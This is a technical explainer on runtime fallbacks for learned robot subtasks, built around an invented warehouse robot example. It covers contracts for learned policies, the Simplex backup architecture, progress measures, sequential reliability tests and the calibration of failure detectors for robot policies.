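# Runtime fallbacks for learned subtasks that break their contracts

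## Learned subtasks, their contracts and the switch to a backup

A runtime fallback is a second controller that takes over a running machine when the first stops behaving as its designers promised. Control engineers have built such fallbacks for factories and aircraft since at least the 1990s. Interest in them has grown with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from rewards, by trial and error. Training produces a policy, a function (usually a neural network) that computes the machine's next action from what it observes.

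A policy can perform very well and still be hard to inspect, because engineers can check little beyond its behaviour. Engineers usually divide a component that is too complicated to check whole. Here, they split a long task into subtasks, train a separate policy for each, and write a contract for each policy that specifies where it may start, where it must end, by when and how reliably. If every policy keeps its contract, the whole task works. If one breaks its contract during a run, the robot is left partway through the task under the control of a failed policy, and something else has to take over.

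### Splitting a task into learned subtasks

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for this kind of division, called compositional reinforcement learning, for machines that fully observe the state of their surroundings. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to machines with a partial view, such as a robot that steers by images from its own camera.

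A state, in this framework, is a full description of the situation at one instant: position, speed, what the gripper holds. Each subtask has a set *I* of entry states, from which its policy may start, a set *F* of exit states, which the policy must reach, and a time horizon *T*, counted in steps. The subtask specification adds a probability *p* and demands that

Pr(reach *F* within *T* steps, starting from *s*) ≥ *p*, for every state *s* in *I*.

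The contract must hold from every starting point. If it only required good performance on average, a policy could meet it while failing every time from one difficult starting point.

A second rule is that, for any two subtasks, the exit set of one must lie either entirely inside the entry set of the other or entirely outside it. If it lies inside, the second policy may start wherever in that exit set the first one stops.

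Under these rules, a planner can ignore the details of the environment and use a small model in which each subtask is a single move. The move succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a failure state with no way out. Neary and colleagues prove that if each policy achieves its *p* from every entry state, the real machine reaches the final goal with at least the probability that the planner computes in the small model. Their proof matches each successful path in the model with a set of real paths that is at least as probable, and these sets do not overlap, so their probabilities add up.

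The calculation can also be run backwards, using an optimisation to find the subtask probabilities with the smallest sum that would give a required probability for the whole task. For three subtasks in a row and a requirement of 0.95, it would set each probability to about 0.983, because three numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. If a policy still falls short after using up its training budget, the algorithm caps that subtask's probability at the level the policy reached and plans again. Neary and colleagues tested this on a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms, using one policy per room. The system planned routes around the rooms its policies could not master and did no training for rooms it did not need.

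All repair in this framework happens before deployment. If a policy runs out of time during an actual run, execution stops and the run counts as a failure in the model. Neary and colleagues provide no backup controller to take over.

### The warehouse robot

The example used throughout is a warehouse robot that drives to a shelf, picks a box and carries it to a dock. A separate learned policy runs each of these three subtasks. Each policy succeeds with probability 0.95 and usually takes 20 seconds, and each subtask has a deadline of 120 seconds. Each policy also has a slower, simpler backup controller that needs at most 90 seconds for the same subtask. The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

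The contract for picking might read as follows. The policy may start when the robot stands in front of the right shelf with an empty gripper. It must end with the box in the gripper and the arm folded, a state from which the carrying policy may start. In between, the arm must stay out of the aisle.

A good run takes about a minute. With no backups, the chance that all three policies succeed is at least 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, so as many as one delivery in seven may fail. This bound holds even if failures are not independent, because each 0.95 applies from every entry state, whatever happened on the way there.

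### How a contract that held in training breaks

The first reason is that the contract promises a probability of success from the worst entry state, and Neary and colleagues point out that designers can only estimate this from trial runs. If the picking policy succeeds in 95 of 100 runs from one entry state, its true probability of success there could plausibly be anywhere between 0.89 and 0.98. Untested entry states are harder to deal with. If the policy always fails from one per cent of its entry states, a hundred starting points drawn at random will all miss those states more than a third of the time.

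Such a pocket may matter far more in the warehouse than it did in testing. Neary and colleagues draw the starting states for training uniformly from the entry set, but in deployment the driving policy determines where picking begins. If the driving policy tends to stop slightly to the left of the shelf, and the picking policy fails from there, the robot will meet a case that was rare under uniform sampling many times a day.

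In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on keeping unverified controllers within limits, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) warn that guarantees derived from a model lose their validity when the real system deviates significantly from it. A worn wheel or a new kind of cardboard may be enough to cause this. The handover between subtasks can also go wrong. A policy has to stop when it reaches an exit state, so it needs a mechanism that recognises exit states. Neary and colleagues assume that such a mechanism exists for machines with a partial view, but on a real robot it is another component that can fail.

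Finally, a promise of 0.95 allows for failures. A picking policy that drops one box in twenty has kept its promise over the long run, yet in the twentieth run there is a box on the floor. The word "breach" therefore needs pinning down. Here it means an event in a single run, something a monitor can react to while the robot is working. Whether the probability itself is lower than promised is a question about many runs. Four kinds of breach cover what can go wrong in one:

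| Breach | In the picking subtask | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Started outside its entry states | The robot stops a metre short of the shelf and the picking policy starts anyway | At once, if the robot can measure its position |
| Left its permitted conditions | The arm swings out into the aisle | At the moment it happens |
| Stopped making progress | The gripper closes on the box, slips, and tries again, over and over | After a while, and only with some measure of progress |
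| Missed its deadline | After 120 seconds the box is still on the shelf | At second 120 |

A policy that starts outside its entry states has not broken its contract, because the contract covers only starts from those states. The fault lies with whatever put the robot there. This distinction hardly matters during execution, since the policy is now running without a guarantee. But a designer tracing the cause should check the driving policy and the handover before retraining the picking policy.

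A stall, the third breach, eventually leads to a missed deadline, the fourth, but checking for both gives the backup time to act. A monitor that detects a stall at second 25 leaves the backup 95 seconds, whereas one that waits for the deadline leaves it none.

Neary and colleagues' specification covers entry states and deadlines, but it has no separate clause for conditions that must hold while the subtask runs (touching the lava simply fails the task) and no notion of progress. A contract used at runtime needs both.

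### The Simplex architecture

Most fallbacks follow a design that grew out of a problem unrelated to learning. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories that kept outdated control software because replacing it was too risky. In one of their scenarios, a research department demonstrates a better production process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refuses to install it because the last attempt to change the control code took the whole process down.

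The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and use the majority result. This fails for upgrades, a problem the three engineers called a paradox. If a minority of the computers gets the new program, the others outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If the majority gets it and it contains an error, the system fails.

The designers stopped requiring identical outputs and let two controllers act quite differently as long as both satisfied the same requirements on the state of the plant. They kept a trusted "safety unit" next to the new software, routed the new software's communications through it, and replaced the software in charge whenever it violated the requirements. To demonstrate the result, they let audience members insert bugs of their choice into the program that was balancing an inverted pendulum. By their account, the control could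 get better but not worse.

Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the Simplex architecture to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a semiconductor manufacturing process, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*. Lui Sha turned the upgrade method into a general principle in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises the idea in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

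The architecture has three components. The complicated controller that normally runs the machine, known in the Simplex literature as the advanced controller, is here the learned policy. The backup controller is simple enough to verify. The decision module determines at each step which of the two controls the machine.

In each control period, which lasts a fraction of a second, the sensors deliver the current state and the learned policy proposes an action. The decision module then tests whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state after one more period, meaning a state from which the backup controller can keep it safe. If so, the policy's action goes to the motors. Otherwise, the backup controller acts instead.

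Testing whether a state is recoverable, rather than whether harm has already occurred, gives the backup a chance to prevent that harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

Decision modules carry out their test in different ways. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a test that rejects any proposed command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) describes a common alternative that ignores the particular command. Designers shrink the recoverable region by the farthest the state could move in one period, and the system switches to the backup as soon as the state leaves the smaller region. The second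 test takes less computation, but it will sometimes interrupt a policy that was about to turn back by itself.

The safety argument covers one period at a time. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state at the start of a period. If the test passes, the policy's action cannot take the machine out of the recoverable region before the next test. If the test fails, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. Either way, the machine starts the next period in a recoverable state. The argument requires no assumption about the learned policy, so it still holds if the policy is badly trained or a person is in control instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

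Only the backup controller and the decision module need to be trusted, but correct code in both is not enough. Sha says designers must also verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller and that the simple controller always runs on time. On a robot that runs both on one computer, a policy that takes up too much processor time could disable its own backup. The guarantee also depends on a correct model of the machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well, but a physical failure can change how the machine responds and so invalidate the original design. A worn wheel, for example, may make both the policy and the backup unreliable.

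Runtime assurance means keeping an unverified controller within limits during operation. Simplex is one of its two main families, and the other is filters that alter individual actions. At each step, a filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that keep the machine in a safe set. The policy always keeps some control, and the corrections can be slight. A filter may well be the better tool for keeping the robot's arm out of the aisle, but it doesn't help when a policy has stalled. If a gripper slips and retries endlessly, it is harmless at every step, so the filter passes every action through unchanged.

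### Safety and liveness

Computer science distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties, and the stalled gripper is a liveness problem. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the arm hitting someone. A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the box arriving at the dock. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the box might still arrive later. A monitor can therefore catch safety violations but never violations of pure liveness.

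A liveness requirement with a deadline, such as "the box leaves the shelf within 120 seconds", is bounded liveness, and it fails at a definite moment, here second 120. If the state includes a clock, the requirement is a safety property whose bad event is the clock reaching 120 with the box still on the shelf. Much of the machinery of Simplex then carries over in principle, but a state now counts as recoverable only if it also leaves enough time for the backup to finish.

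Simplex was built for safety in the narrow sense. In their 1995 report, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi already separated safety specifications, which exclude states that cause damage or injury, from performance specifications such as response time. In the design by Mehmood and colleagues, the backup considers only safety and leaves mission goals to the advanced controller. This is a good choice because a backup that only moves toward safer states can do so quickly, so the decision module can keep a smaller margin and leave the advanced controller in charge more of the time. Such a backup is also enough for a software upgrade, since it keeps the plant within its limits while engineers withdraw and repair the faulty module.

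The warehouse robot needs a backup that can finish the job, because one that only stops it in the aisle with its arm folded keeps people safe but doesn't get the box to the dock. The Simplex tradition includes such backups. The Boeing 777, one of Sha's examples, has a secondary flight controller that can fly the aircraft and is based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747. In his other example, a fast but unverified sorting routine runs under a timer. If it doesn't finish in time, or a quick check shows that its output is unsorted, a slow but proven routine sorts the list instead. This comes close to a subtask contract, with an exit condition, a deadline and a backup that meets the same exit condition.

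In Sha's sorting system, a small verified program lets the fast routine rearrange items but prevents it from adding, changing or deleting any. If the fast routine fails, the list is still complete, and the slow routine can take over because it can start from any list. A robot lacks this advantage, since a picking policy that fails halfway may leave the box hanging by one corner. The 90 seconds promised for the backup are useless unless the backup can start from there.

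## Writing a contract that can be checked during a run

A backup starts from an easier state if it takes over before the box hangs by one corner, so the monitor has to detect trouble early. It can detect only what the contract states in measurable terms. The specification that Neary and colleagues use for training gives a monitor only the deadline to check once the policy has started. A runtime contract adds tests on sensor readings that the monitor can repeat at every step.

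### Entry conditions and conditions kept throughout

The entry test runs once, before the policy gets control, and compares the robot's position, speed and gripper with the entry set. Most of the work is translating conditions like "the box is firmly held" into sensor readings like "the gripper measures at least 20 newtons". *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), which applies Simplex to a small ground rover, uses a contract format that helps with this. Each contract lists a component's inputs, its outputs, an assumption and a guarantee, so a reader can check that the component receives or produces every quantity in the guarantee.

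The rover example also shows how to write conditions that must hold throughout. The rover must never run out of power, but a test for an empty battery fails only when the rover is already stranded. The contract instead requires the battery to hold more energy than the trip back to the last power station would take. A monitor can track that margin as it gradually shrinks.

Some conditions allow time to respond. For example, if a person comes within two metres, the robot must stand still within one second. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. They translate three patterns into small monitors: a condition always holds, a condition comes true by a deadline, and whenever one thing happens another follows within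 a fixed time. For the third pattern, the monitor starts a clock when the person comes within two metres. If the robot stops within one second, the monitor goes back to waiting. Otherwise it enters a "bad" location that it cannot leave. Monitors for several clauses run side by side, and the run breaks the contract as soon as one enters its bad location.

### Why "eventually" never fails

Reaching the exit doesn't fit this scheme unless the contract sets a deadline. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses three verdicts for an unfinished run: true whatever happens next, false whatever happens next, and undecided. "The robot eventually reaches the dock" is a pure liveness property, so it stays undecided until the robot arrives, however long the robot has stood still, and then becomes true.

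Adding the other conditions helps only partly. Suppose the contract is "the box stays in the gripper until the robot reaches the dock". If the robot drops the box on the way, the contract is broken, and if it arrives with the box, the contract is met. But while the robot stands in the aisle holding the box, the contract remains undecided.

The word "until" also matters because it ends the obligation at the exit, which suits a subtask. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) has an example that lacks this limit, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". A monitor can refute that but never confirm it, since a failure could still follow the success. A standing requirement such as "every box that a customer requests eventually reaches the dock" can be neither confirmed nor refuted during a run, because an overdue box may still arrive and a future request may go unanswered.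 Amjad and colleagues conclude that a monitor for such a property is useless.

One repair is a deadline, the second of Maderbacher and colleagues' patterns. A good way to choose the deadline is to plot the share of test runs that have succeeded by each point in time. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots that move objects between bins, uses this curve. The curve levels off below 1, and the remaining gap is the share of runs in which the policy reached a state it could not recover from. Waiting beyond the point where the curve flattens gains almost nothing. If the carrying policy's curve were flat after 30 seconds, the last 90 of the 120 seconds allowed would be more useful to the backup.

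### A progress measure and its step bound

The other repair detects a stall before the deadline. A progress measure is a function *V* that assigns every state a nonnegative number, and the contract requires this number to fall by at least a fixed amount ν at every step until the policy reaches its exit. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) uses such a test to supervise a learned policy that drives a 6,000-kilogram robot to a goal. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor compares the measure with its previous value.

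A bound on the running time follows by subtraction. Say the measure starts at *V*₀ and *n* steps in a row pass the test. Then it now stands at *V*₀ − *n*ν or lower. It cannot be negative, so *n* is at most *V*₀/ν. The next step must either reach the exit or fail the test. The policy therefore runs for at most

1 + ⌊*V*₀/ν⌋ steps

before it finishes or the backup takes over (the brackets mean rounding down). This turns "eventually" into a bounded requirement, with a time limit that depends on where the run began.

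In the warehouse, let *V* be the length of the remaining route to the dock. It starts at 20 metres, the monitor tests it ten times a second, and the policy normally covers 0.1 metres per step. With ν at 0.02 metres, the bound is 1,001 steps, or about 100 seconds. That allows a very slow policy, but a breach near the end would leave the backup 20 seconds when it may need 90. With ν at 0.08 metres, the bound is 251 steps, or about 25 seconds, which leaves the backup enough time. However, the test then fails whenever the robot drops below 0.8 metres per second for a tenth of a second, which could happen at any corner.

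Testing over longer time intervals eases this conflict. Suppose the route must shorten by 4 metres in every block of five seconds. The same subtraction gives at most 1 + ⌊20/4⌋ = 6 blocks, or 30 seconds, which leaves exactly 90 seconds for the backup. A robot that normally drives at one metre per second can now pause for a second in each block, but a stall can go unnoticed for up to six seconds.

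The derivation doesn't assume that *V* measures progress well. Any non-negative function gives the bound, even the output of an unverified neural network with its negative values set to zero. But a poor measure can cause many needless interruptions. In 20 simulated runs, Heydari Shahna and colleagues' supervisor returned control to the learned policy 320 times under a rule about making up lost progress, so it must have taken control away about as often. Without a supervisor, the same policy reached the goal in all 20 runs. Every interruption came from a second test, which requires *V* to fall by more the further the robot is from its goal state.

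### Where the measure comes from

Straight-line distance is the obvious choice but often a bad one. Suppose the dock lies directly behind the rack, 8 metres away through the shelves but 20 metres away along the aisles. The robot must first drive away from the dock, so the distance rises from the first second and the monitor calls the backup on every run, even though the policy would have succeeded 95 times in 100.

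Route length avoids the problem because it already counts the detour. *On-Line Permissive Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for scLTL Specifications* (2020) gives a general version for finite-state systems, where a state's rank is the fewest steps in which some controller could reach the goal. A learned policy that takes a longer route for good reasons will sometimes raise the rank, because the rank assumes the best controller. On a coarse grid, a robot crossing a wide cell also shows no progress until it leaves the cell. Heydari Shahna and colleagues' policy chooses its actions from a grid, but they use a continuous measure of progress so that movement inside a cell counts.

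A designer can also try to prove in advance that *V* falls at every step under the policy, which makes *V* a certificate. An alarm then means that the real machine has departed from the model. The computation these proofs need grows quickly with the number of state dimensions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) compares checking a grid over all states with checking along one trajectory. At 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid needs a trillion points and the trajectory needs 100. The paper's monitor therefore verifies the certificate during the run, only for states the machine could reach within a short lookahead. The paper develops this method for barrier functions, which certify that a machine stays inside a safe set, and not for progress measures.

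Many training algorithms also produce a possible progress measure as a by-product, the value function, which estimates the total reward or penalty still to come. Whether it tracks progress depends on the reward. Neary and colleagues suggest a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, which makes the value equal to the probability of success. For a perfect policy this is 1 throughout, so it shows no progress. If training discounts later rewards by one per cent per step, a policy that is certain to arrive in *n* steps has the value 0.99ⁿ. Taking the logarithm to base 0.99 then gives the number of steps left, provided the network's estimate is accurate. A value of 0.134, for example, means 200 steps to go, and the count falls by one each step.

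Costs are harder to check because the value can rise even when nothing has gone wrong. With the same discount, the value equals this step's cost plus 0.99 times the next value, so if the value is 50 and this step costs 0.2, the next value is 49.8/0.99, or about 50.3. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, add a correction term to the value function and require only that a weighted average over the next several steps be below the current value. In their one-dimensional example, the controlled system is stable for any discount factor above 1/3. The step-by-step condition could certify this only above 0.81, and averaging over two steps lowered that limit to 0.62. A monitor can't use future values, but it can check the last few steps, as the five-second blocks do.

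### The carrying contract in full

The contract for carrying the box can now read as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Clause | Condition | When the monitor tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Position on the map, speed, gripper force, arm angle, distance to the nearest person, clock | – |
| Assumption | Nobody blocks the route for more than one second in any five | Every step |
| Entry | Robot at rest in front of the shelf, gripper force at least 20 newtons, arm folded, route at most 20 metres | Once, before the start |
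| Kept throughout | Gripper force at least 20 newtons; arm folded; speed at most 1.5 metres per second; robot at rest within one second of a person coming within two metres | Every step |
| Progress | Remaining route shorter by at least 4 metres, or exit reached | Every five seconds |
| Exit | Robot at rest within 5 centimetres of the dock marker, box still in the gripper | Every step |
| Deadline | Exit reached within 120 seconds, including any time the backup needs | Every step |
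| Reliability | From every entry state, the policy reaches the exit without breaking a clause with probability at least 0.95 | Across many runs |

Without the assumption, two clauses of the contract would conflict. A robot that stops for someone standing in the aisle meets the safety condition but fails the progress condition. Calling the backup would not help, since it would have to wait for the same person.

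### One failure and many failures

One dropped box doesn't break the reliability clause, and even several may not. A policy that succeeds exactly 95 per cent of the time will fail three or more carries in about one of every thirteen batches of twenty. The contract therefore needs two separate checks. A run-level breach occurs when a clause fails during one run, and the robot then calls the backup at once, whether or not the policy meets its promised 95 per cent success rate. A fleet-level breach is evidence from many runs, across all the robots that use the policy, that its success probability is below the promised figure. Engineers then have time to retrain the policy, withdraw it or lower the figure. An operator who confuses the two will either withdraw a sound policy after one dropped box or delay the backup to collect more data.

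The simplest check across runs is a fixed threshold. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a procedure for vetting robot policies before deployment, requires a grasp success rate of at least 0.92, a drop rate of at most 0.03, no collisions and an average cycle time no more than 1.1 times a baseline. The reliability of a measured rate depends on the number of runs. A policy with a true success rate of 0.95 would fall below 0.92 in about one in ten batches of 50 runs.

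In deployment, engineers will want to check each result as it arrives. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot policies, warns that stopping a trial whenever one chooses produces too many false positives unless the test corrects for it. An engineer who applied an ordinary test at the five per cent level after every carry would, given enough carries, reject even a policy that meets its contract.

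A sequential test lets the designer check the contract after every run. This one is a one-sided form of the test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and it works like a bet against the contract. Suppose the designer wants to detect a drop in the success rate from 0.95 to 0.85. An account starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If the true rate is 0.95, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × (0.85/0.95) + 0.05 × 3 = 1. If the rate is higher, the account shrinks on average. A fair bet that starts at 1 reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20, since otherwise a gambler who always stopped there would come out ahead on average. If the alarm is set at 20, a policy that meets its contract therefore has at most a five per cent chance of ever triggering it, however often anyone checks. As with the bound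 for the whole delivery, the runs need not be independent.

After 20 carries with three failures, the account is about 4, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If a fourth failure follows and then a fifth on carry 27, the account reaches 21 and triggers it. A policy with a true success rate of 85 per cent will trigger the alarm after roughly 50 carries on average. At 90 per cent it takes more than 300, so the test is slow to detect small shortfalls.

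The account also reacts slowly to a fault that appears late. After 200 carries with ten failures, exactly the promised rate, it has shrunk below one ten-thousandth, and if a wheel wore out at that point the alarm would need nearly 200 more carries. Opening a new account every week solves this but allows up to one false alarm in twenty weeks on average. More detailed data may also shorten the wait. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential tests to measures other than success and failure, and a carrying time that rises gradually from 20 seconds to 27 might reveal a worn wheel before any box is late.

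All this depends on how the engineers count runs that the monitor cut short. If the backup takes over at second 25, nobody knows whether the policy would have recovered. Excluding these runs would make the policy look more reliable than it is, because most of them were going badly. The reliability clause counts any broken clause as a failure, so the designers must also measure the original 0.95 with the same monitor running. Otherwise, an overly strict progress test will make an unchanged policy appear to be in fleet-level breach.

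## Detecting a breach in time

The contract for carrying a box compares sensor readings with limits, and sensor readings are never exact. A position estimate may be off by a few centimetres, and in a camera image a box behind the gripper can look as if the gripper is holding it. Averaging more readings would remove much of this error, but waiting for them leaves less time for the backup.

### Checking the clauses with imperfect sensors

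At the handover between two subtasks, the monitor must check whether the robot is in one of the next policy's entry states. Suppose the picking policy may start anywhere within 10 centimetres of a marked spot, and the position estimate is never off by more than 3 centimetres. If the monitor accepts only estimates within 7 centimetres of the spot, every start it accepts is valid. It will also reject some valid starts, such as when the robot is 5 centimetres from the spot but is estimated to be 8 centimetres away. These rejections do little harm at a handover, because the robot can drive up again.

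Error limits usually hold only with some probability, and an entry test combines several of them. If each of six readings is within its limit 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all six are within their limits only about 74 per cent of the time. Designers can bring the combined figure back to about 95 per cent by widening each limit until it holds about 99.2 per cent of the time. A sensor may also fail altogether, and a missing reading must not count as a pass. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that perception software report "unknown" or a degraded status when this happens.

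The exit test can also be wrong. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers falsified the "finished" signal in robots that carry out commands in sequence. An error rate of 10 per cent did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success did serious damage, probably because the planner moved on to the next command too early. Missed successes did less damage, but the experiment's errors were independent of one another, whereas a real detector that misses a finished subtask may keep missing it. In the warehouse, a false "picked" signal would send the robot off without its box, unless the carrying contract's entry test detected that the gripper measured no force.

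Conditions that must hold throughout pose a different problem, because the monitor tests them so often. If the force reading drops below 20 newtons by chance in one test out of a hundred, a carry with 200 tests will trigger a false alarm 87 per cent of the time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses a common remedy, raising an alarm only after three suspicious camera frames in a row. If errors were independent, this rule would cut the false alarms in the carrying example to about one run in 5,000, while delaying detection by 0.2 seconds. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. For example, a reflection on the lens can easily last more than three frames.

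Measurement error is another reason to test progress over five-second blocks. Suppose each estimate of the remaining route is off by up to 10 centimetres, so the difference between two estimates can be off by 20. A test run ten times a second would check for a fall of only 2 or 8 centimetres, so chance would largely decide the result. An error of 20 centimetres hardly matters when each block requires a fall of 4 metres. The errors also don't build up over the run, because each block starts from the reading that ended the previous one, and the measured falls add up to the first reading minus the last. That total is at most 20.2 metres, so a run can pass at most five blocks, and the 30-second limit still holds.

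The deadline is the easiest clause to check. It needs only a clock and a reliable test for the exit.

### Predicting failure from the policy's behaviour

Some failures don't show up in any single sensor reading. A gripper that holds a box by its edge may measure 20 newtons until the box falls. The warning signs are in the camera images, but nobody can write a formula for them, so researchers train failure predictors. Most of this work concerns two overlapping kinds of policy. Generative policies draw their actions at random from a learned probability distribution. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both usually produce actions in chunks, short sequences that the robot carries out before the policy computes the next chunk.

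*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes the form these predictors share. At every step, the predictor computes a failure score, and it raises an alarm the first time the score reaches a threshold. The time of that alarm is the detection time. The failure onset is when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls so badly that somebody has to intervene. A good alarm comes before the onset or soon after it.

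Sentinel, an influential 2024 monitor, measured how much a policy's successive plans contradicted each other and used a vision-language model to judge whether the robot was still making progress. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes this work, describes Sentinel's aim as detecting failures while they occur, not predicting them. Later systems try to predict failures so they can warn earlier.

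Distribution shift, when the robot sees something unlike its training data, can give early warning of a breach. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures this shift with two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to imitate it on images from successful runs. Their outputs differ more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so the difference serves as a score.

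Policies cope with many unfamiliar scenes. When Römer and colleagues tested an older detector that looks only for unusual images, it raised an alarm in 76 per cent of successful runs. They therefore add a second score for the policy's uncertainty. To compute it, they draw many action chunks for the same image and measure how widely the chunks scatter over a grid of possible movements. The ordinary variance would be misleading because a policy that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces two tight clusters of plans, which have a large variance even though the policy is not uncertain. Their detector raises an alarm only if each score, summed over a short time window, is too high.

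Other predictors use different signals. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the internal activations of a VLA model, using successful and failed runs from several tasks. *ActProbe* (2026) uses only the policy's output actions, so it suits policies whose internals engineers can't access. *CheckVLA* (2026) predicts what each action chunk should lead to and compares that with what the robot then observes.

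### What the experiments found

Römer and colleagues tested their detector on five tasks, from stacking blocks in simulation to folding a rope with a real robot arm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, in simulated tasks with added disturbances. The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time.

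| Detector | Runs | Failures detected | False alarms among successful runs | Average alarm time, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions, thresholds with a guarantee | Five tasks, two of them on real robots | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, thresholds without a guarantee | The same | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| No movement, OpenVLA-OFT | 481 in simulation, 66 failed | 88% | 7% | 60% |
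| No movement, π0.5 | 481 in simulation, 55 failed | 52% | 7% | 59% |

The tasks differ too much for a ranking, but the first two rows come from the same runs and show the downside of an earlier alarm. The rule for combining scores matters as much as the threshold. When Römer and colleagues let either score trigger the alarm, with the guaranteed thresholds, the detector caught 98 per cent of failures but also interrupted 82 per cent of successful runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which covers six real tasks with about 80 runs per policy, still lets either of its own two scores trigger the alarm. This rule suits a robot that could hurt someone better than one whose failures mostly waste time.

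When a policy rarely fails, even a modest false-alarm rate makes most alarms false. In one set of tests in *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026), π0.5 failed in 58 of 1,936 runs. At the measured false-alarm rate of 9.7 per cent, about 182 of the successful runs set off an alarm. Even if the detector had caught all 58 failures, about three in four alarms would have been false.

SAFE addresses a harder problem, detecting failures in tasks the detector has never seen. Its real-robot data covers 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and three of the tasks were kept out of training. In simulation, on tasks outside the training set, the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one in about 78 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The best competing method was 4 to 5 points lower.

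That figure may overstate the detector's performance. It is based on the highest score in the whole run, and failed runs usually last longer, which gives the score more time to rise. One version of SAFE adds up its outputs, so its score can only grow. In the data of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted the full 220 steps allowed, so counting the steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When they looked only at the early part of each run, the no-movement monitor's result on the same kind of comparison fell from 98 to 64 per cent.

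Published detection times need similar care because papers measure them differently. Römer and colleagues average only over the failures their detector caught, whereas SAFE and *ReAP* (2026) count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. A detector that catches half of all failures, each 30 per cent of the way through, would score 0.30 by the first method and 0.65 by the second. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* defines lead time as the number of action chunks left in the run, so an alarm long after the box has fallen still gets a long lead time if the robot keeps trying until the time limit. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares the alarm with the onset of the failure, which is more informative. A backup needs an alarm before the failure becomes visible, and ActProbe's developers report such alarms, including in real picking tasks.

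### Calibrating the threshold

Many of these detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses a sample of successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose engineers record 19 successful picks, note the highest failure score in each, and set the threshold at the largest of these 19 numbers. If the next successful pick happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the new one exceeds the threshold is 1 in 20. This limit applies to the whole run, and it holds even if the score is a poor indicator of failure.

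Scores often start low and rise during a run, so a single threshold may be too lenient at the start. SAFE and Römer et al. instead use a curve, the average score at each moment plus a margin chosen so that most successful runs stay below the curve throughout. VLA-FAIL keeps a constant threshold because its real tasks vary a lot in length, and second 30 may be the middle of one run and the end of another. The thresholds without a guarantee in the table limit the false-alarm rate separately at each moment, so the chance of a false alarm adds up over the run.

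The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, so a detector that never goes off would satisfy it. It also holds only on average over all the samples of 19 picks the engineers might have recorded, and about one such sample in seven would give a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent. Römer and colleagues calibrated each of their real tasks on ten successful runs, and by the ranking argument ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

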